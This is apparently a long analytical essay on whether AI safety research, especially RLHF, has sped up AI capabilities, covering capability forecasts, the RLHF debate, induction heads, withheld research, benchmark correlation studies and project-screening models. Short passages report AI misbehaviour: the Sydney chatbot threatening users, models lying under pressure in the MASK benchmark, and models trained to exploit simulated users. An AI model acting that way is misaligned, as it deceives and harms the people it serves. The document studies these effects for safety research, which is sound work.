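The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the test most similar to finding software exploits. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The forecasters also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. That forecast was partly about OpenAI's judgment. When OpenAI first applied the high rating in July 2025, it called this a precaution and said it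 had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Good forecasts of how fast capabilities will improve are useful for protective work. If a trend suggests that models will match professional security researchers in a year, a government knows roughly when it needs better defences. But none of the 421 respondents had to say which research would raise the Cybench score. The trend line doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to publish a paper on attention, and it can continue smoothly even if the methods behind it change completely from one year to the next.

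### Forecasting biological danger

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when models would reach several biological capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports that most participants did not expect this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

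The forecasts proved wrong by five years or more within a few months, largely because the forecasters misjudged what AI could already do. OpenAI had announced o3 by the time most of them replied, but they had no test results for it. Any biologists who had last tried a chatbot a year earlier would have had a poor idea of current capabilities.

The experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if companies kept their models' parameters private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

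Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the language models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict how many in each group would complete all three tasks:

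| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people out of 76 and four out of 77. With so few successes, the 95 percent interval for the group with language models runs from roughly 2 to 13 percent. That range excludes the median forecast of 27 percent, but the trial was too small to show whether the models helped a little or not at all. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard these tasks are for beginners. However, the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

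The two studies are consistent if models learned to answer experts' questions sooner than expected, but novices struggled to turn the answers into working experiments. A forecaster could have predicted the virology score exactly and still have been wrong about the trial. Developers have since released better models than those tested in the trial. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

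## Safety research that fed capabilities

Critch was rating fields made up mostly of other people's work, whereas the researchers who got RLHF working on language models had to judge their own research while at a company that was building frontier models. They and their critics have argued publicly since early 2023 about how much this research sped up AI, which makes RLHF the best-documented case of safety research possibly advancing capabilities.

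### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to a podcast interview with him (Filan, 2021). Eight weeks after ChatGPT launched, he explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) why he still stood behind the work.

Many plans for controlling stronger AI systems depend on training them with human judgments that are slow and expensive to collect. In debate, for example, two systems argue opposing sides and a person picks the winner. Christiano recalled that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it. He wanted to get the simplest version working so that people could study its failures and improve on it.

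This work was close to product development from early on. In 2017, Christiano and Alec Radford tried the method on LSTM language models, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which had to build much of its own software for handling language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. After the 2020 summarization paper, Christiano thought the method was ready for products, and some of the team began applying it to them, which led to InstructGPT.

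Christiano thought this work had sped up AI only slightly. He argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it. He also wrote that "imitation learning works nearly as well," meaning supervised training on good answers, and that other people would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He thought avoiding RLHF would only have led to faster progress later, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then rushed ahead when they found out.

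In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called both figures wild guesses, but they are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

### Habryka's reply about ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to the defence in a comment there on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

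Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model and a free chat window that anyone could use. Most people had not noticed how good language models had become, and he expected them to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought it made more sense to ask how much sooner investment came because of ChatGPT than to count the whole $10 billion.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting everything start-ups and large technology companies spent on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that. They still disagreed about the delay, because Habryka thought that this money went more directly towards general AI than most investment did, and that ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

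| Source of the estimate | What it imagines removing | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment and racing that followed ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A commenter in 2026 | Everything the safety community did to advance capabilities | At most 2 to 4 years |

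These are all guesses about different quantities. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share about 4 to 8 weeks. Safety researchers' share is even smaller if someone else would soon have developed the method.

### Supervised training and rival groups

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, revisited the argument in *What just happened?*. Ngo cites InstructGPT's best-known result as evidence against Christiano's claim about supervised training, interpreting it as a small RLHF model beating a supervised model more than 100 times its size. But the larger model had only been pretrained, so the result provides little evidence about supervised training.

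OpenAI offered two models in 2022 that allow a closer comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning, to imitate human-written answers and the model outputs that people had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. Text-davinci-002 also used a form of human feedback, because human ratings determined which model outputs it imitated.

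Habryka and Ngo both point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. Ngo states that Microsoft had not used RLHF to train it. Habryka's source for the same claim was a guess by Gwern Branwen, who had no inside knowledge. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly.

Later experiments by Meta partly support each side. In May 2023, Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. In 65 percent of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's. Two months later, Meta reported that reinforcement learning had been highly effective for its cost in training Llama 2. Supervised training alone could probably have produced a chatbot good enough to attract wide attention in 2022. RLHF may have mattered more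 for preventing bad answers, which a company has to worry about once millions of people are trying to provoke them.

Habryka said that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. But DeepMind had announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT. Irving, a senior author on the Sparrow paper, had moved there from OpenAI, so neither laboratory's work is good evidence that outsiders would have developed the method.

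Academic work is better evidence. In September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models, researchers in Darmstadt and their colleagues published a summarization system that learned a reward from human ratings and then optimized it with reinforcement learning. A few months earlier, Jaques and colleagues had trained chatbots on signs of approval in people's replies. Google's LaMDA, described in January 2022, used human ratings to filter and rank its answers without reinforcement learning.

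The idea did not depend on OpenAI's safety team. But without them, a polished version for a model of GPT-3's size might have come a year or two later, because few groups had such a model and even fewer were collecting human comparisons.

### Whether delay stores up faster progress

Christiano's last argument is about an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that people can exploit quickly once they start trying. To see what the argument depends on, suppose capability is hardware multiplied by algorithms, both start at 1, and hardware doubles every year whatever anyone does. Suppose also that models are realistic enough for researchers to study serious risks when capability reaches 64, and dangerous when it reaches 256.

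| What happens to algorithms | Years to reach 64 | Years to reach 256 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every year | 3.0 | 4.0 | 12 months |
| No progress for two years, then quadruple every year | 3.3 | 4.0 | 8 months |
| No progress for two years, then double every year | 4.0 | 5.0 | 12 months |

If developers catch up quickly, holding back doesn't postpone danger, and it shortens the period when safety researchers can work with realistic models by four months. If they don't catch up, holding back postpones danger by a year without shortening that period. Christiano expected something like the second row. He also believed that most effective safety work would happen when models were close to being dangerous, so he cared more about the last column than about the date.

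The model's weak point is its assumption that hardware grows at a fixed rate. ChatGPT drew enormous sums into chips and data centres. If releasing a product early also speeds up hardware growth, danger arrives sooner and researchers may have less time to study realistic models. One reply to Ngo's essay defends part of the argument by pointing out that if progress starts earlier, there are still fewer chips available at each level of capability.

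Ngo also objects that people used the same reasoning to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would slow progress later. If they speed up every input, little is left to slow it. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, finds most of Christiano's other arguments solid but replied that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect."

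### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it called the model a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods with slightly different data. Ngo describes WebGPT, published in December 2021, as another ancestor of ChatGPT. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser and answered questions with references. People first showed the model how to search and then compared its answers. OpenAI presented the work as a way to improve factual accuracy.

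Ngo remembers John Schulman, who led WebGPT, arguing that the project could be seen as alignment research, roughly because models that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers with safety motives joined. Another commenter, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team but did not work on WebGPT, recalls telling the people involved that Schulman's argument was bad. Two people independently remember the argument, but neither account shows how much it influenced anyone's decision to join.

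Ngo's understanding is that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and Ngo quotes an unnamed researcher from the team who described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman said in a 2024 interview that the chat project had started with browsing as a main feature and that the team later put less emphasis on it. The two accounts are compatible, so the connection is well supported, but only Ngo makes the claim about the code.

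This means the safety researchers contributed more to ChatGPT than their work on RLHF would suggest, but it does not show that ChatGPT could not have been built without them. Schulman had developed PPO and was interested in useful products, and Christiano thought Schulman would have built something equally good without RLHF. Habryka doubted this, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have chosen other work if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use.

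### Language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

In the same exchange, Christiano said that the strongest case against safety researchers was their part in training large language models, rather than their work on RLHF. The published record supports his view that this part was large. Dario Amodei, a lead author of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, designed and led the GPT-3 research, according to its statement of contributions. He was also the senior author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu, both authors of OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF, helped build the software for training GPT-3.

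People's motives are harder to establish. *What just happened?* quotes a 2019 remark by Amodei from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*: "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". The remark supports the claim that he justified larger models partly as a tool for safety research. Ngo believes that Irving favoured scaling up GPT-2 and that Christiano opposed it. Christiano confirmed his position to Ngo, but only years later.

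Ngo's essay originally gave the scaling-laws paper as an example of research that Amodei was unwilling to hold back. Ngo had to withdraw the accusation after commenters replied that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months. One commenter had also heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing them. Ngo had drawn the wrong conclusion from the paper's author list, despite having worked at OpenAI soon afterwards.

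Other companies were already building larger models. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, three months before the GPT-3 paper, and Hestness and colleagues had published scaling curves for language in 2017. But GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model that used all its parameters for every token. Most models that matched its size came out a year or more later, after their developers had seen its results. Amodei's group may therefore have brought models of that size forward by about a year, a much larger effect than any plausible estimate for RLHF alone.

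DeepMind's leadership had favoured agents that learn in simulated worlds and paid relatively little attention to GPT-2. In a passage Ngo quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby credits Irving's arrival from OpenAI with tipping the balance towards language models. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, and DeepMind later used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla. Irving then led the work on Sparrow. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later said that he had expected RLHF to fail but that it proved necessary for a real chatbot.

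If Mallaby is right about Irving, one safety researcher's job change had a large effect on DeepMind. It probably had a smaller effect on Google as a whole, because another Google group had published the 11-billion-parameter T5 in 2019 and was already working on LaMDA.

Anthropic's first paper, in December 2021, described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that hardly any such assistants existed, so Anthropic was building the product to have something to align. But Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 and did not release it before ChatGPT. That decision also matters in judging the company's effect on the race, although nobody knows how much time it gained.

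Marks accepts that much alignment research has made AI more profitable, but argues that this was almost unavoidable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, such as ignoring what the user wants. Judging whether the work was worthwhile therefore also requires an estimate of its benefits, and Marks thinks today's models could do far more damage than they do. Ngo doesn't claim to know whether faster progress has been bad overall. Ngo's main complaint is that researchers justified prestigious and well-paid work with claims about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody could check, and that their colleagues rarely challenged them.

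### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network and have much less contact with products. But one of their best-known findings helped people design competitors to the transformer.

Anthropic's interpretability team described induction heads in 2021 and 2022. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern the model has already seen. Suppose a passage mentions "Okavango Delta" and later reaches "Okavango" again, and treat each word as one token. The network finds the next word in two steps:

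1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector some information about the token before it, so the vector for "Delta" now records that "Okavango" came first.
2. When the model reaches the second "Okavango", the induction head looks for a token that followed "Okavango" earlier. It finds "Delta" and makes that word more probable as the next one.

The team found that these heads form during a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Most of the detailed evidence came from small models.

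In December 2022 Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford used this finding while developing H3, a language model built mainly from state-space layers, which, like linear attention, keep a fixed-size memory of earlier text. To learn why earlier state-space models were worse at language, they ran tests including a small artificial task based on induction heads, in which the model had to recall what had followed a special token. Attention solved it completely, while one earlier state-space design was right about 36 percent of the time. The researchers then designed a layer that could remember specific tokens and compare them, which also solved the task. H3 came close to a transformer's performance on ordinary text.

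Hyena, which Michael Poli and colleagues published two months later, used similar tests to guide the design of a model built from long convolutions. It matched a transformer's quality on passages of about 2,000 tokens with 20 percent less training compute. Neither design is known to be in a leading model, but Mamba, a widely used state-space design from 2023, adapted H3's layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super combines Mamba layers with attention.

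Interpretability probably made little difference here. The H3 team also used associative recall, a test that measures nearly the same ability and that Ba and others had used in 2016 to study fast weights. Without the research on induction heads, the team would still have had a good way to find the weakness. Interpretability contributed a useful test and an explanation of why it mattered, whereas RLHF gave companies a complete training method.

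The researchers who found induction heads could have predicted that explaining how transformers use earlier text might help someone build an alternative architecture. They would have had much more trouble predicting which architecture would benefit, or whether anyone would use it in a frontier model.

### Withholding research

In November 2018, Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that to avoid this risk, the institute would keep most new results internal unless someone specifically decided to publish them. MIRI wanted a clearer basic understanding of how intelligent systems could work, and Soares thought this might help people build them as well as control them. The policy also let researchers follow an idea without first deciding whether it was safe to share.

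Two years later, MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Outsiders still can't tell whether the policy prevented any spillover, because MIRI may have had nothing that would have helped a developer. The secrecy also kept other researchers from correcting the work or building on it.

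Informal cases are easier to check because others later published the same ideas. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning) more than a year before it became mainstream, and apparently kept fairly quiet about it to avoid speeding up capabilities. The commenter from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team had also urged the volunteer research group EleutherAI not to publicise it. Google researchers published the method in January 2022. The commenter now doubts that staying quiet made any difference and might not do it again.

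Jan Kulveit, from a research group in Prague, gives a similar example in the comments on *What just happened?*. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed giving language models space to think and building software around them so they could act as agents. The group thought both ideas would advance capabilities and wrote nothing about either. Other developers pursued both, and OpenAI announced o1 the following year.

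Kulveit's main point is that incentives favor publishing capability advances. A group that publishes one gains money, staff and reputation, while a group that withholds one gets almost no credit, because nobody else knows what it had. Kulveit's group had trouble keeping people and raising money for several years, though its funding has since improved. These examples also suggest that one small group's silence does little to delay an idea that is obvious to other people working with the same models.

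### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Amodei's argument for larger models and Anthropic's argument for its own existence both depend on the premise that useful safety research requires very capable systems. In 2026 a researcher tested this premise on 521 papers and blog posts about AI safety, published between 2019 and 2025 and drawn from annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol read them and rated how much each one's main result depended on the most capable models of the time. It could not rate 44, leaving 477.

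| Score | Meaning | All rated work | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Needed no AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | Needed a frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The need for strong models varied a lot by subfield. All 43 theoretical contributions scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5 percent of the interpretability work. Most research on evaluations scored 3. Control research, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9 percent, since a model too weak to get around a safeguard is a poor test of it.

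The researcher rated ten papers by hand and gave five of them the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five scores differed by one point, mostly between a 2 and a 3, so the size of the middle group is uncertain. None of the ten papers received a 4 from either rater, so the accuracy of the most important category is unchecked. The researcher also had the model rescore 100 papers with instructions biased towards finding dependence on frontier models, and still only 5 percent received a 4.

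Some of the scores of 4 look doubtful. A 2024 OpenAI paper that trained o1 to reason about safety rules before answering got a 4 mainly because it tested no weaker model, which doesn't show that a weaker reasoning model would have failed. There may also be errors in the other direction, because the dataset leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where research that needs frontier models is probably most common. Citations are also a weak measure of a paper's value, and papers about famous models may attract more of them just because the models are famous.

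Each paper is scored relative to the frontier at the time. A 2024 experiment on Llama 2 counts as not needing a frontier model, but nobody could have run it in 2019. The share of work scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88 percent in 2019–2022 to 61 percent in 2023, when capable chatbots became widely available, and has changed little since. The dataset is therefore good evidence that most safety researchers can work with models slightly behind those of the leading companies, but it can't show how much of their research would exist if those companies had never built the earlier models.

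## Rules for judging research by its effect on capabilities

People argued over RLHF years after its developers had chosen to work on it. Other researchers have since proposed rules to apply earlier, when picking a topic or at least before publishing.

### Reporting two measurements

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked anyone who proposes a safety method to report how much it improves a safety metric and how much it changes a standard measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. More accurate image models are usually also better at detecting unusual images, so a new detection method improves the balance between safety and capability only if it improves detection more than higher accuracy alone would. They advised especially cautious researchers to avoid general capability gains altogether.

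They also wrote a checklist for authors. Besides asking why the work helps safety more than capability, it asks:

- How could this work speed up general capabilities or bring severe risks closer?
- Does it advance tasks that capability researchers already work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
- In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill?
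- Does safety improve only alongside other capabilities, or because of them?

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the checklist for several papers, including some of their own. One of these tested whether AI agents behave morally in text adventure games. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, they had modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text faster. They admitted that this contributed to capabilities research, but left the box for general goals unticked because other tools gave similar speedups. That was probably fair, but a less scrupulous author could use the same argument to excuse a much larger contribution.

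RLHF is a good test of both tools. InstructGPT's scores on several standard language tests fell after training, so a researcher who relied on such tests could have reported a safety gain with no capability gain. A researcher using the checklist would have noticed the capability gain, because it lists helpfulness and following instructions as general goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warned about training on users' preferences, since users prefer smarter models, but InstructGPT was already public by then.

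The two measurements require a working method, so researchers can't use them to choose a topic. The checklist can help with that choice, if researchers answer it honestly about work they want to do.

Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that plenty of neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger models. The later finding that few safety papers needed a frontier model supports their argument, at least for published work.

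### Correlating safety scores with capability

Hendrycks later suggested a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the following procedure for language models:

1. Collect many models' scores on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
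3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component, and it serves as each model's capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

With only two positively correlated benchmarks, each would have a weight of 1/√2. A model 1.2 standard deviations above average on one and 0.8 above on the other would score (1.2 + 0.8)/√2 = 1.41. Across the 26 chat models in the study, the capability score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in scores on the 12 benchmarks.

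The last step uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties. n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Ren and colleagues oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. Some of their results for chat models were:

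| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
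| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Correlations below 0.40 counted as low, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. GPQA is on the list because its creators hoped it would help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but developers now report it as an ordinary science test.

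Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise those scores just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve.

Even two measures of the same property can give opposite results. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One model might always be 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. The Brier score therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across language models, the Brier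 score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a purer measure of calibration error.

Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability. They collected plausible arguments on both sides for most topics, but they didn't ask anyone to predict the correlations. Their results suggest a fairly simple rule: tests of what a model knows generally track capability more than tests of how it tends to behave. They mentioned this distinction but warned against relying on it.

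The method also measures only one direction of influence. It can show that more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark, but not whether safety research makes models more capable. Work on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 might do nothing for capability, and work on one with a correlation near zero might lead to a better training method. The correlation is good evidence about whether a safety benchmark measures what it appears to measure, but much weaker evidence about which research to avoid.

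### What later studies found

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They put a model in a situation where lying would be useful, then asked it about the same fact neutrally several times to find out what it believed. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, whether or not the belief was true. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The scoring may explain some of the negative correlation, because a model with no consistent belief can't be counted as lying, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

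*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. Both results fit the distinction between knowledge and behaviour, so someone who relied on that distinction in 2024 would have predicted them reasonably well.

However, correlations from a few models can be misleading. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.7, and models from the same company are not really independent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on a broad knowledge test. Across 20 models, the correlation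 was 0.16. When they averaged accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, the correlation across 20 models was 0.71, so the result also depended on how they scored the benchmark.

Safety benchmarks can also give conflicting results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of supposedly the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) needed three separate factors to describe eight safety benchmarks adequately: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and a third concerning harm in context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.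 A method could therefore raise a refusal score without raising capability and still leave a model no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark useful. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) took 11 of the models from the safetywashing study and trained them with GRPO to please simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. Most of the safety benchmarks that didn't track capability also failed to predict which models would learn to exploit these users. Sycophancy scores did predict this in one of the three settings, where models that were less sycophantic before the training tended to exploit users less (a correlation of −0.87).

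### Whether useful safety work can avoid spillover

Paul Christiano thinks it is a mistake to try to avoid spillover altogether. Unreliable and dishonest models are hard to sell, so fixing these faults makes products more valuable, and he expects much good safety research to solve problems that companies already have. He would score a project by its safety progress minus X times its effect on the pace of AI, where X measures how bad acceleration is. Under this rule, a project with ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration beats a project with one unit of safety progress and no acceleration if X is below 9.

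Christiano also thinks the total effect is small. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover completely, he would expect progress to speed up by less than 1 percent. This is a rough guess, and he agrees that the facts of a particular case could change it. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building stronger models just to study them sooner.

Hendrycks replied that a more valuable product isn't necessarily a more capable one. For example, training an image model to resist adversarial inputs makes it safer to use but lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a forum post reviewing safety topics, Hendrycks and a co-author recommend working on honesty rather than truthfulness, because truthfulness also requires knowing more facts. They recommend teaching models about lasting values such as wellbeing instead of users' preferences about tasks. They expect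 that research on making models averse to gaining power will either reduce capabilities or leave them unchanged.

The two men are partly talking about different things. Hendrycks is right that honesty and aversion to power add little to a model's ability to write software exploits. But commercial value brings investment, which buys the compute that makes later models more capable, and ChatGPT suggests that this indirect effect can be larger than any change in test scores. Methods from the topics with the least spillover also protect people only if they are adopted. Hendrycks and his co-author acknowledge that this may not happen when they ask which military would want a model that avoids gaining power.

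### How accurate a screen must be

*Project Proposal*, a forum post, points out that nobody seems to have thoroughly studied when safety researchers should worry about advancing capabilities, and that these researchers have an obvious motive to decide their own work is fine. A simple model can at least make the trade-offs explicit, though its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose a funder is considering 100 protective projects. Each would bring one unit of benefit, but 10 would also do h units of harm each through large spillovers. A reviewer flags suspicious projects, and the funder drops them. A reviewer with 70 percent accuracy flags 7 of the 10 projects with spillovers, but also 27 of the 90 without. That leaves 66 projects, 3 of which have spillovers, for a net benefit of 66 − 3h.

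| Accuracy | Spillover projects dropped | Other projects dropped | Net benefit if h = 3 | Net benefit if h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| 50% (chance) | 5 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 70% | 7 | 27 | 57 | 42 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 79 | 74 |

Screening at chance accuracy halves both the benefit and the harm, so a funder does better to fund every project if the projects are worth funding on average, and none if they aren't.

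At 70 percent accuracy, only 7 of the 34 flagged projects have large spillovers, so dropping all 34 is worthwhile only if h is above 34/7, or about 4.9. If h is above 22, even the projects that pass do more harm than good on average. At 90 percent accuracy, screening is worthwhile once h is above 2. In the earlier experiments, experts were right about half the time and the best AI predictors about three quarters of the time. However, they were predicting which methods work, which may be easier or harder than predicting spillover.

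Christiano and Hendrycks disagree largely about two numbers in this model. Christiano thinks h is usually small. Hendrycks thinks there is plenty of other good work to do, so little is lost by dropping a project. If researchers who lose funding for a project can switch to a harmless one worth half as much, the threshold at 70 percent accuracy falls from 4.9 to 2.4.

**One project with most of the effect.** In this case h still averages 8, so the total harm is still 80, but one project accounts for 72 units and the other nine share the remaining 8. If the reviewer is equally good at spotting large and small spillovers, the expected net benefit at 70 percent accuracy is still 42, but the outcome is unlikely to be near 42. The funder ends up with about 63 if the reviewer catches the big project and about −8 in the 30 percent of cases where the reviewer misses it. At chance accuracy, the two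 outcomes are about 46 and −26, and they are equally likely.

Exceptional results are often hard to foresee, so the reviewer might judge the big project less accurately than the others. If the reviewer has less than a 39 percent chance of identifying it, screening does worse than funding everything, even if the reviewer is right about 70 percent of the other projects. The funder would also have trouble learning whether the reviewer is accurate, because the outcome depends almost entirely on one project.

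**Someone else does the work.** This case again assumes equal spillovers, but when the funder drops a project with a spillover, there is an 80 percent chance that another group produces the same spillover within a year. If a year's delay avoids a tenth of the harm, dropping the project avoids 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.24 units on average, instead of 8.

| Accuracy | Net benefit, nobody else does it | Net benefit, 80% chance that someone does |
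|---|---|---|
| No screening | 20 | 20 |
| 50% (chance) | 10 | −19 |
| 70% | 42 | 2 |
| 90% | 74 | 22 |

Screening with 70 percent accuracy now does much worse than no screening, and screening with 90 percent accuracy barely helps. At 70 percent accuracy, the threshold for h rises from 4.9 to about 17.

This assumes that nobody else would do the protective part of a dropped project. If others were as likely to do that part as the commercially useful part, dropping the project would sacrifice less protection and the threshold would return to 4.9. But companies have more reason to reproduce the commercially useful part. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put 39 percent under improving human feedback, which also makes products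 more useful, and only 4 percent under power-seeking tendencies. So a funder who drops a project is more likely to lose its protective benefit than to prevent its spillover.

### Judging fields, projects or results

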